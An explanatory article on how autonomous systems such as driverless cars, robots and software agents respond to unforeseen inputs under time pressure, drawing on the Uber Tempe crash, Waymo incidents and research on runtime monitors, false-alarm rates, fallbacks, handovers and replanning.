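# How autonomous systems should act on unforeseen inputs when time and resources are limited

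## What makes an input unforeseen, and why the system must still respond

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts with little or no human supervision. Examples include driverless cars, drug pumps that adjust their own dose, controllers in chemical plants, and software agents, built on language models, that edit files and databases for their users. Engineers prepare such a system for the conditions they can list, but they can't list every condition it will meet. It therefore sometimes receives an input that nobody prepared it for, often with little time to respond and no engineer at hand. Researchers in safety engineering, machine learning and planning have all studied the problem of how it should respond, mostly under different names.

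A car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) may detect an object 60 metres ahead that its software cannot classify. Something very like this happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Using lidar, which measures distance with laser light, it then relabelled her "other", then "vehicle" again, and between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact it kept switching between the two. Midway through that interval, the car was about 60 metres from her. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it predicted the path of a woman who had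 been walking across the road for several seconds as that of a stationary object or a vehicle driving along the next lane.

Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Under those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers about 26 metres while braking builds to this maximum, slowing to 15 metres per second, and another 16 metres before it stops. If an object is 60 metres ahead, that leaves 18 metres, which the car covers in nine-tenths of a second. In that time the software must either identify the object or brake without knowing what it is.

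### What counts as unforeseen

An unforeseen input is an input or situation outside what the makers designed, trained or tested the system for. Whether an input is unforeseen depends on the design, so a poor design can leave even a very ordinary event unforeseen. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the company trained them for it. The software, however, could not assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking. It could project a crossing path from the observed motion of the woman crossing the road only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. The NTSB held that anyone testing in a city should anticipate people crossing midblock.

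Developers usually write down the conditions under which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) cites the European aviation regulator's version, which covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the term operational domain model (ODM) for much the same thing. Uber confined its Tempe tests to mapped routes off the highways, at no more than 45 mph, without heavy rain or snow. The fatal trip met all of these conditions. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that a system can leave its domain by accident. It can also meet a scenario inside the domain that nobody identified,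 and they consider it impossible to list every scenario for a setting as open as a city street.

A component fault, in which part of the system stops working to its own specification, can look like an unforeseen input but is a separate problem. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the examples of a camera that produces blurred images and a software module that works in Celsius when the rest of the system works in Fahrenheit. The Tempe car reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, so it would presumably have passed a self-test. The two problems differ in cause but can have the same effect on later components. A blurred picture of an ordinary street, for example, may be as unfamiliar to an image classifier as a sharp picture of something new.

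Sensor noise is variation in readings that the designers have measured and allowed for, such as a distance reading that fluctuates by a few centimetres. It becomes an unforeseen input when it exceeds that allowance, for instance when fog is thicker than the designers anticipated.

An event that someone planned for can still be unforeseen in its scale. One Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had designed its driverless cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But the cars occasionally requested confirmation before proceeding, and so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

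In a deliberate attack, somebody chooses the input. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) point out in *Expecting the Unexpected* that attackers look for the aspects of a system that its developers did not prepare for, so a successful attack will often be an unforeseen input as well. How often such an input occurs by chance is then a poor guide to how often the system will face it. Attackers can also exploit a predictable response. For example, if a car stops for every unknown object, anyone can stop it by putting a cardboard box in its path.

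Whether an input is unforeseen is a separate question from whether the system mishandles it. Dario and colleagues stress that a model can cope with an input quite unlike its training data and fail on one that closely resembles it. Hodge and colleagues give road signs as an example. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain (ODD) of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the training images may hardly cover it. A third sign may be in the training data, yet the model may have failed to learn it because of how its developers tuned it. In that case the input was foreseen and the failure is a development defect, although it would look the same to a passenger.

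Marron and colleagues think more thorough preparation would not eliminate the problem. People will invent new objects after the system is in service, and owners will not always install the updates. Developers skip unlikely events to save time and money. Buyers take systems to places the developers never studied, and ordinary events combine in more ways than any test can cover. They also list attackers as a source of unforeseen inputs. The experience of the largest robotaxi fleets fits this view so far. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was expanding to 15 US cities while its cars kept running into situations for which they had no script.

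The same paper formally defines an object, event or state as unexpected for a system if the system has no representation of the concept it belongs to, or has one but cannot match the input to that concept at run time. Both conditions applied in the Tempe crash. Uber's software had a category for pedestrians but failed to put the victim in it, and it had no representation of a jaywalker's intention.

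### Three ways of falling outside a design

How a system can respond to an unforeseen input depends on how much of that input it can perceive. In *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, Wray, Jones and Laird (2025) use "design scope" to mean all the assumptions, explicit or not, that went into building an agent. For example, an autonomous car built for North America may have been trained only to drive on the right. They sort situations outside the design scope into three categories.

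The mildest kind of unforeseen input is *out of distribution*. The system's concepts still fit the situation, but the values, or their combination, lie outside its experience, so it can't recommend any action with confidence. The paper's example is a car trained on roads with limits below 100 mph and then told to drive much faster. The car still has nearly all the information it needs, including its speed, the position of the lane and the distance to the vehicle ahead. It can also extrapolate a little. If the brakes hold, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the car needs about 1.7 times as much distance at 130 mph as at 100. But it has no evidence that its tyres, steering and learned habits still behave as they did at lower speeds.

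Next is a situation *outside the designed features*, in which the sensors record what matters but the system has no concept with which to pick it out. For example, a camera-based lane-following system that was never trained on snow may encounter a snowy road. The image may well contain clues that a human driver would steer by, such as the tracks of earlier cars or posts along the verge, but the software relies only on lane markings, which are missing. It may be able to detect that it has lost the lane, but it cannot determine why or what it could use instead. The Tempe crash belongs mostly in this category, because the sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds and the system's design wasted that data.

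The last category is *out of observation*, where the sensors never capture the decisive fact in a usable form. Wray, Jones and Laird imagine a car near an active volcano that cannot distinguish lava from rock, so it plans its way around lava exactly as it would around rock. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot whose lidar may not detect a translucent wall. In both cases, the system can have a clear picture and high confidence and still be wrong, and it may have no internal sign of the error. Any useful information has to come from another source, such as a map or a warning broadcast.

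Wray, Jones and Laird contrast out-of-distribution situations with those beyond design scope in one place, but list them as a kind of beyond-design-scope situation in another. The term is usually broader in machine learning, where an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is any input unlike the data a model was trained on. That includes entirely new kinds of object, which they would often put in their second category. Detection methods use this broader sense.

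### Why waiting is also an action

A desk program that receives input it cannot parse can print an error message and stop, with little effect on the world. Most systems that act in the world do not have this option. The Tempe car, for example, kept moving while its software delayed braking. When the software determined, 1.2 seconds before impact, that a collision was imminent, it began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second period without emergency braking in which the software could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. The car travelled nearly 19 metres in that second. Uber included the delay because braking violently for false alarms is also dangerous.

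Slower processes also continue when a system cannot interpret an input. An infusion pump that cannot interpret a new reading keeps delivering the drug at the last rate, and if it stops instead, the patient goes without. A software agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave some of them in both places or in neither, and may leave a lock in place that keeps everyone else out. Even a stationary car can block traffic. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos from the outage that showed Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing while traffic backed up.

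Engineers therefore prefer to prepare a fallback, a response that replaces normal behaviour once that behaviour can no longer be trusted, such as pulling over or switching to a fixed dose. Ideally, the fallback leads to a safe state, in which the system can remain without unacceptable risk. A car is usually in a safe state when parked at the kerb, but not when stopped across a junction. An aircraft in flight has no safe state it can reach quickly.

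A system must handle an unforeseen input only when two conditions hold: it cannot refuse the input without consequence, and no one else can take over in time. A program that sorts scanned invoices fails the first condition, because it can set an illegible page aside for a clerk with almost no consequence. For the second condition, let T be the time left before the last useful action has to begin, and H the time another person needs to notice the problem, understand it and take control. The condition holds when H is greater than T. For the car at 60 metres, T was 0.9 seconds if the aim was to stop short.

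On paper, Tempe failed that second condition because an operator was in the driver's seat to intervene. In practice, she was looking down at her phone until about a second before impact. The software gave no alert when it began suppressing the brakes, and its first audible warning came 0.2 seconds before the collision. The presence of a human is therefore weak evidence about H. Under the newer UN regulation that UN News (2026) described in June, an automated driving system handles all driving tasks without relying on a driver and must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

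Developers can also set integrity properties before deployment, which are conditions that every state or action of the system must satisfy. For example, a car must always be able to stop within the road it can see to be clear, and a pump must never exceed a given hourly dose. Traditional monitoring components check similar safety properties, which Dario and colleagues describe as the product of system-level safety analysis by domain experts. Such properties rule out some actions, but it is much less clear whether they leave exactly one permissible action, or any.

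### What runs short

A shortage of time brings shortages of other resources, including computation and energy. The processors in a car that might run a slower, better model on an unfamiliar object are also steering the car, and the steering cannot be interrupted. Energy matters most to machines that carry their own supply. A drone that hovers while it waits for advice uses charge it needs to get home.

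Shortages of human attention are less visible. Uber had cut its test crews from two operators to one, and the NTSB found that this raised the demands on the remaining operator and removed a layer of safety. Waymo's confirmation procedure had worked during smaller outages, but it broke down when a single cause led cars all over the city to send requests at the same moment, a surge that staffing for the average day does little to absorb.

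The last item, the number of actions the system can still undo, is easier to overlook. Wray and colleagues write that elapsed time, consumed resources and physical changes often make a situation impossible to reverse. A driver can release a brake, but reversing a pump cannot withdraw a drug from the bloodstream, and an agent can restore a deleted record only while a backup exists. A system with several reversible actions left can try one and see what happens, while a system with none cannot undo its next guess.

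To some extent, a system can trade one of these resources for another. Marron and colleagues propose building in the rule "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". This works well for a car because halving its speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter, though slowing down creates problems for whoever is driving behind. Slowing down is not always right, however. Their paper opens with a picture of Japanese motorists in 2011 who saw a tsunami coming up the road, turned round and drove away.

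## How a system recognises an unfamiliar input, and what an alarm leaves open

The rule "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down" only helps a system that can detect its own lack of understanding. Uber's software in Tempe did not treat its changing labels for an object as a warning. Engineers usually assign this detection to a separate component, a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the conditions, inputs and outputs still justify relying on the system.

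### Three places to look for trouble

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they examine. An ODD monitor checks explicit rules about the operating conditions, often using sensors that the machine-learning model does not use. For example, a landing system can compare its satellite position with the approach paths it was built for. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can verify and certify the monitor. Under safety assurance guidance, developers should show that a system can recognise the limits of its operating conditions. But an ODD monitor will not detect a strange object in permitted conditions.

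An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares an input with the training data before the model processes it. It might measure an image's brightness, or use a second model to check whether the content resembles anything in the training set.

The remaining kind, which Dario and colleagues call an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor, looks for signs of error in the model's internal values, its confidence, or the consistency of its outputs over time. A model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right. A check for labels that keep changing is one example, and it would have detected many changes in Tempe.

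This differs from common usage. Most of what machine-learning researchers call OOD detectors read the model's internal values or outputs, so Dario and colleagues count them as OMS monitors. They reason that an alarm from such a detector could mean either that the input is strange or that the model has misread an ordinary one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines model scope more narrowly and proposes discarding a prediction whenever the internal features that the model has been shown to rely on are absent, even if the picture looks normal and the model's confidence is high.

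Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each kind on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD monitor checked six quantities, including distance (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) and roll (within 10 degrees either way). Only 64% of the 12,212 training images satisfied these limits, so they dropped the rest and trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways. The OOD monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training set. The OMS monitor recorded the ranges of the network's internal values during correct detections in training, and rejected predictions whose internal values fell outside those ranges.

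They then tested everything on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them, by a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the true runway. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

| Monitor | Errors rejected (% of all images) | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
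| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together the monitors roughly halve the errors that get through, mostly because they reject 41% of all images, including many that the network had right (about three quarters of those rejected). Rejecting the same number at random would have cut the errors that got through to 12.0% of all images, compared with the 10.5% achieved. Among the predictions that the aircraft could still use, the error rate falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. On these images the ODD and OOD monitors picked out errors barely better than chance, while the OMS monitor did nearly twice as well as chance. The ODD monitor's purpose, though, is to keep the network within conditions for which the developers have evidence, and an image outside those conditions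 may still be an easy one.

The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise or extra brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the OMS monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. Because an OMS monitor depends on the model's internal values, whatever disturbs the model can disturb the monitor too. However, the OOD monitor rejected correct results on 58.7% of images in medium fog and missed most of the errors under medium frosted blur. Dario and colleagues recommend running the monitors in series, with the ODD check first and the OMS check last, but they consider the loss of availability still too high for safety-critical use.

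### How a detector turns a picture into an alarm

Most detectors reduce an input to a single number and compare it with a threshold. One widely used number is the Mahalanobis distance, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, set out before criticising it. An image classifier first converts a picture into a long list of numbers, called features, and then chooses a label from them. After training, the developers run the training pictures through the classifier again and record the average features μ of each class c, together with a matrix Σ that describes how widely the features vary and how they vary together. For a new picture x with features e(x), the detector computes

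D(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of normal spread. Suppose there are two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the nearest class average is (10, 3). A picture at (14, 3) scores (4/2)² = 4. A picture at (10, 5) is closer in plain distance but scores (2/0.5)² = 16, because the second feature rarely varies that much. With a threshold of 9, only the second picture would raise an alarm.

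The choice of threshold matters as much as the score. Developers usually set it so that a large share of familiar inputs pass, say 95%. This requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but it does not show how many of them the detector will catch. Li, Lu and colleagues tested scores based on the classifier's confidence, using 14 image models. When the threshold let through 95% of familiar images, it also let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

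A stricter limit on false alarms makes this worse. In *TERMon* (2026), a detector that used Mahalanobis distance and falsely flagged 1% of familiar images caught only 4.9% of unfamiliar ones. The model had learned to recognise small pictures of animals and vehicles, and the unfamiliar images showed house numbers. Some familiar pictures were hard to classify, and the model's uncertainty was as high for them as for the house numbers. The paper's own monitor caught 13.6% at about the same false-alarm rate. That rate is weak for a single image but useful over many, because 100 unfamiliar images would produce about 14 flags, compared with one for 100 familiar images. But collecting that many images takes time. A camera that takes ten pictures a second supplies nine in the 0.9 seconds that the car at 60 metres had to spare.

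Developers can instead tune the threshold on examples of things that go wrong. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, describe the standard search, which scores every example, sorts the scores, calculates a performance measure at each possible cut-off, and keeps the best cut-off. But a monitor is meant to catch threats that nobody anticipated, and developers can only tune it on threats they have examples of. If they knew which threats to expect, they would normally add examples of them to the training data.

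Even the score used to tune a monitor can mislead. Dang and colleagues began with F1, a common score that combines precision (the share of rejections that were justified) and recall (the share of errors that the monitor rejected). In 116 of their 864 experiments, the threshold that maximised F1 on the tuning examples rejected every input in the test. They attribute this to imbalanced tuning sets. A monitor that rejects everything is useless, but if 80% of the examples deserve rejection, it has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89, which is hard to exceed.

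### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor examines 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are unforeseen. It catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which would be an excellent result by the standards above. It raises 95 real alarms and 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995 false ones, so about 0.2% of its 50,090 alarms are real.

If the monitor in a car examined one input per second, these alarms would arrive every 20 seconds for eleven and a half days. A car that made an emergency stop at each one would brake hard three times a minute and endanger everyone behind it. Its owner would disable the monitor, or its developers would add a delay to filter out the false alarms, much as Uber did with its one second of action suppression. For even half the alarms to be real, with the same 95% catch rate, false alarms would have to fall from 5% of ordinary inputs to about one in 10,500.

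With 526 false alarms for each real one, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the harm prevented in one real case outweighs 526 needless responses. That is almost certainly not true of emergency braking, but it may well be true of easing off the accelerator or checking with a second sensor. The figure of 100 in a million is only an assumption, since nobody can measure how often a system will meet things that nobody foresaw.

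*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces this point to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting intruders in computer networks, and argues that researchers still have no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. Laboratory tests tend to hide the problem because they contain so many failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector of failed software-agent runs on data in which 87% of the runs had failed, and at least 97% of its flags were correct. The detector caught 63% of failures and flagged 10% of sound runs. At those rates, only a quarter of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. The paper advises choosing the threshold by the number of alerts that staff can handle.

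*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured such a drop. A detector's flags were right an average of 95.5% of the time on two data sets where most items were real cases, but 18.3% of the time on another where real cases made up 10.5% of the items.

### Treating an alarm as evidence

A system can also weigh an alarm together with its other information. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated platoon, a line of self-driving vehicles that follow a human-driven leader at a set distance. A neural network read the speed-limit signs, and a method called SafeML checked whether each reading could be trusted. SafeML compared the colours of the new image with those of the training images for the sign the network reported. It flagged the image if a statistical test put the chance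 of so large a difference at 1% or less in any of the three colour channels.

The flag then went into a Bayesian network, a model that links variables through conditional probabilities. The other variables included the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. The network calculated a probability for each of six states, from S0 (fully safe) to S5 (critical failure of the machine learning). Each state had a recommended action, which for S5 was to fall back to a simpler form of cruise control.

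Without SafeML, the Bayesian network made S0 the most likely state, at 42%, whenever the vehicle appeared to be within the limit, even if the sign reader had misread the limit. With a SafeML flag, S5 became the most likely state in all eight reported cases, at 42% or 54%, although speed and distance looked normal in several of them. In two of the eight, the sign reader was right, so the flag was a false alarm. Arshadizadeh and colleagues call the resulting fallback non-disruptive. That is plausible for a change of cruise control but would be much less so for hard braking.

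The study also reports "occasional false negatives", meaning unreliable readings that SafeML failed to flag, but gives no miss rate. When SafeML raises no flag, the probabilities in the study's tables are identical to those of the system without SafeML, so a misread sign can again produce a verdict of fully safe. The absence of a flag ought to make an error somewhat less likely, but how much less depends on the unreported miss rate. Because the study concentrated on images that the sign reader had misclassified, it can't show how often SafeML would interrupt a platoon on an ordinary day.

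### Should a monitor look for unfamiliarity or for errors?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should try to detect a model's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. Operators want to know when the model is wrong, and unfamiliarity is only a vaguely defined proxy for that. When they brightened a set of test images in steps, the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%, but no particular step marked where the images stopped being familiar. It is still possible to check whether the model got each image right, at least if somebody has labelled it.

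One study used 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two types of neural network to simulate a perfect detector, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new classes of object, which the model is bound to get wrong, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were instead blurred, brightened or deliberately altered by an attacker, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions. Real detectors ranked differently depending on whether they were judged on finding unfamiliar images or finding errors, so a developer who picked the best detector of unfamiliar images might not get the best detector of errors.

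This argument about how to judge a monitor seems to me right in substance and hard to answer. It is less useful for unforeseen inputs, because measuring errors requires labelled examples, and nobody has labelled examples of inputs that no one foresaw, so a monitor can do well on every known kind of error and still miss a new one.

Li, Lu and colleagues doubt that the usual detectors recognise unfamiliarity in the first place, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores based on confidence can also flag an ordinary picture as unfamiliar, because having several objects in the picture can lower the model's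 confidence in any one label. Larger models reduced these errors but did not remove them. Adding a category for "anything else" worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later, and they say this is unrealistic in autonomous driving, for example.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, March 2026) offers a more constructive answer. It keeps both targets and gives each its own score and threshold, so the system accepts a prediction only if the input looks familiar enough and the label looks likely enough to be right. This made image classifiers substantially more reliable when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data. The second score added little in the harder cases, where the unfamiliar images resembled the training data, as the dogs among the cats do.

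Results from robots give some reason to favour Guérin and colleagues' view. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) used five unfamiliarity scores to predict whether a real robot would fail at its task. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.70, where guessing would score 0.5. Robot researchers have responded by mixing methods. *OLED* (2026) describes two monitors, FIPER and SAFE. FIPER combines the novelty of what the robot sees with uncertainty about its next movements, while SAFE learns to predict failure from labelled successes and failures.

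Neither target accounts for harm. A car that mistakes a van for a small truck will probably still drive correctly, while one that mistakes a pedestrian for a stationary object may kill someone. A monitor that counts errors scores both mistakes the same.

### From an alarm to an action

Even a correct alarm leaves most of the decision open. A high Mahalanobis distance could come from mud on the lens, thick fog or a kind of animal missing from the training data, and the score does not distinguish between them. The car should clean the lens or use another sensor if the cause is mud, and slow down if it is fog, but it may need to brake at once for an animal. The score also doesn't indicate how much time the car has to respond, because an object 200 metres away could produce the same score as one 20 metres away. It doesn't show whether the obvious response is safe either, which depends on such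 things as what is behind the car.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, partly address the first of these gaps. Their monitor learns readable rules that link driving conditions, such as weather, type of street, time of day and image contrast, to errors in perception. An alarm can then report which conditions make the camera unreliable, and the planner can use that information. But the rules cover only conditions that somebody chose to record. In Tempe, such a monitor might have reported the darkness, but probably not the software's failure to classify the pedestrian consistently.

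Developers must decide before deployment how the system will respond to an alarm. Hodge and colleagues want every system to have an update strategy that sets out the immediate action for each alert, a way to assess its impact and the steps to correct the cause. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey of robot safety, more specifically recommends that developers write down, for each monitored condition, the assumption at stake, the signal that tests it and how often that signal updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. The survey includes a deadline because detection is useless once it is too late to intervene safely. It also recommends specifying what happens when the monitor itself fails, for instance through stale data or too many alerts.

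For the Tempe car, an entry might have read as follows. The assumption is that the software has correctly identified the kind of object ahead. The signal is the object's label, updated ten times a second, and the threshold is two changes of label within a second. The response is to start braking gently, and the car's controller has the authority to do it because no human could confirm the event in time. The system has to calculate the deadline from its speed and distance rather than use a fixed number. At 20 metres per second, the car has 0.9 seconds to spare at 60 metres, 0.4 at 50 and none at 42. Any time the monitor takes to confirm the signal reduces the time left to respond.

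Developers can fill in such an entry fairly easily for a failed camera or for fog, because they know what has gone wrong. For an alarm that means only "unlike the training data", they have to choose a response without knowing what the input will be. The response must be tolerable for most possible inputs, including ordinary ones, which set off the alarm several hundred times for every real case.

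## The responses open to the system, and when each one fails

In 2020, Marron, Harel and colleagues drew up an early list of general responses to unforeseen inputs. Several of their rules, including the one about slowing down and "When sensing danger, get away", use abstract concepts. Developers have to define which sensor readings count as danger and what getting away means for their machine. A car on a city street might make a U-turn, while a delivery vehicle in a factory yard could reverse.

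Marron and colleagues also suggest giving a system responsibilities as well as goals. A driverless taxi whose only goal is to reach an address has nothing left to do when the road is closed. If it is also responsible for its passenger, it can drive them to a train station or call another taxi. They also recommend that a system probe strange objects, notice when it is repeating a failed action, prepare alternatives, ask for help, and accept help it did not ask for, such as a warning from a passer-by. It should sometimes copy others too. For example, a car in an empty lane beside a lane of queuing cars should probably join the queue. Marron and colleagues collected these ideas from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a student workshop. They did not test them, and the list gives little help in choosing between them.

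Most responses that engineers have built or studied fall into seven kinds. The system can carry on with wider margins, gather more information, return to familiar conditions, run a prepared fallback, hand over to a person, replan, or change its model during operation. Each depends on assumptions about the situation and can do harm when they are false.

### Carrying on, looking again and turning back

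A system can continue its task under its usual controller but with wider safety margins, for example by driving more slowly or keeping a longer gap. This assumes that its concepts still fit the situation and that it can estimate how wrong its readings may be. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that widens its margins as its uncertainty rises, so an unfamiliar measurement makes the vehicle more careful without causing a sudden manoeuvre. But uncertainty estimates are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, and an estimate that is too low makes the margin too small. Margins can also be too wide. A planner that guards against the worst that every nearby driver could do may find no acceptable move, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem.

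Gathering more information works only if there is time to look and looking does no damage. Marron and colleagues imagine a delivery vehicle in a plant yard that finds a large unknown object blocking its narrow route. The vehicle could compare a picture of the object with images on the internet, nudge it gently, and find that it is an empty cardboard box. This is reasonable for a slow vehicle with nobody waiting behind it, but faster vehicles need some protection while they investigate. Zheng and colleagues describe a system in which a quick test flags a strange scene and a slower language model then decides what to do, while the planner keeps a workable fallback trajectory available. The system's developers tested it in simulated driving and on quadrotor landings.

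In Tempe, gathering more readings only used up the time for braking. The car slowed from 45 to 39 mph, but the NTSB attributes this to a planned right turn. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that Volvo's automatic braking, a simpler system that might have acted sooner, was off because its radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors.

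A system can also try to return to familiar conditions. *InFeR* (2025) describes a robot that does this when its camera shows something unlike its training data. The robot divides the image into left, centre and right and works out which parts look unfamiliar. It then backs up through positions known to be safe or turns away from the unfamiliar part, and calls a person only after a set number of failed attempts. This response works only if the system can go back safely. A slow robot in a corridor usually can, but a car reversing along a motorway would endanger the traffic behind it.

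Recovering from failed attempts can help a robot arm handle unfamiliar objects, but only if recovery starts in time. In *ReCoVLA* (2026), a robot given unfamiliar objects, such as a tomato in place of a pumpkin, succeeded in 10.0% of trials without a recovery method and 53.3% with one. *RESETTLE* (2026) lists the failures of another recovery method. In one run, the arm knocked a bowl out of position while placing cream in it, and the monitor never triggered a recovery. In another, recovery began only after the arm had dropped an object and moved on, and the robot did not get the object back before the run ended.

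### Fallbacks and handovers

A prepared fallback works only if the right event triggers it, the parts it depends on still work, and it leaves the system in a safe state. Zheng and colleagues cite a "Blind Safe Stop" that uses only wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors to stop a car after a power failure has cut off all external positioning. Cutting the power, the obvious fallback for many machines, may release a load or make a robot unstable, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics. It is fine for an arm resting on a bench but dangerous for one holding an engine block above someone's hands.

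Developers can prepare several fallbacks in order of preference. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives four for a robot that has no admissible action left, meaning no action that satisfies its integrity properties and leaves it able to keep satisfying them. The robot first tries to stop. If that fails, it reverses to the last state in which it had an admissible action. Next it searches for a new plan, with more candidates and a shorter horizon, and finally it asks a human to take control.

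Stopping comes first because the developers have verified that it is admissible in every state within the robot's operating envelope. Taken literally, this means the other three steps matter only when that verification does not apply or when a stopped robot needs to move again. An unforeseen input can easily put the robot in a state that nobody verified. The paper also recommends that developers report how often a robot uses its fallbacks alongside how often it collides, since a robot that is safe only because it stops constantly is not useful.

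Handing over to a person works only if someone is free, can see enough to judge, and will answer in time. In a study that *Physical AI* describes, ten people supervised simulated robots inserting pegs while also doing a memory task with cards. With ThriftyDAgger, a method for choosing when the robots should ask for help, both the robots and the people performed better than with the next-best methods, and it interrupted the people less.

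A handover led a Waymo car to make a mistake in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was flashing its red lights and had its stop arms out. It sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hit, but the car should have stayed stopped.

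The power cut in San Francisco also challenged the assumption that helpers can deal with each car separately. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Helpers may therefore have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the assistance system treats each car as independent.

A system that asks for help must also decide what to do while it waits. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of software agents, therefore counts a response as a fallback only if the agent itself can still advance the task. When a hospital's registration process failed, the study counted one agent's proposal to take the patient's name verbally and store the data locally, but not another's proposal to reassure the patient. *Physical AI* likewise notes that an alert alone does not establish safety.

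### Replanning and changing the model

A system that replans keeps its goal and looks for a new sequence of actions from its current state. *Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath, 2018) defines when this is possible. In its model, a hazard moves the system from a state on its planned path to another state, t. A plan is *robust* if it avoids every state in which a hazard can occur. It is *resilient* if, after any hazard on its path, another plan leads from t to the same goal. It is *fragile* if some hazard on its path leaves no such plan.

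Replanning can therefore rescue a resilient plan, but it can rescue a fragile one only if the system gains new actions. Mujumdar and colleagues propose hiding some of the system's actions from the planner and revealing them when a hazard leaves no other way to the goal. Planning with fewer actions is faster and uses fewer resources. In their example, revealing hidden actions lets a wheeled robot cope with an oil spill. If the hidden actions do not help, Mujumdar and colleagues consider outside support mandatory.

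All of this assumes that the system can tell which state it is in and what its actions will do there. If a car mistakes lava for rock, replanning won't help, because every new route will be based on the same mistake. The car may even lose the chance to turn back.

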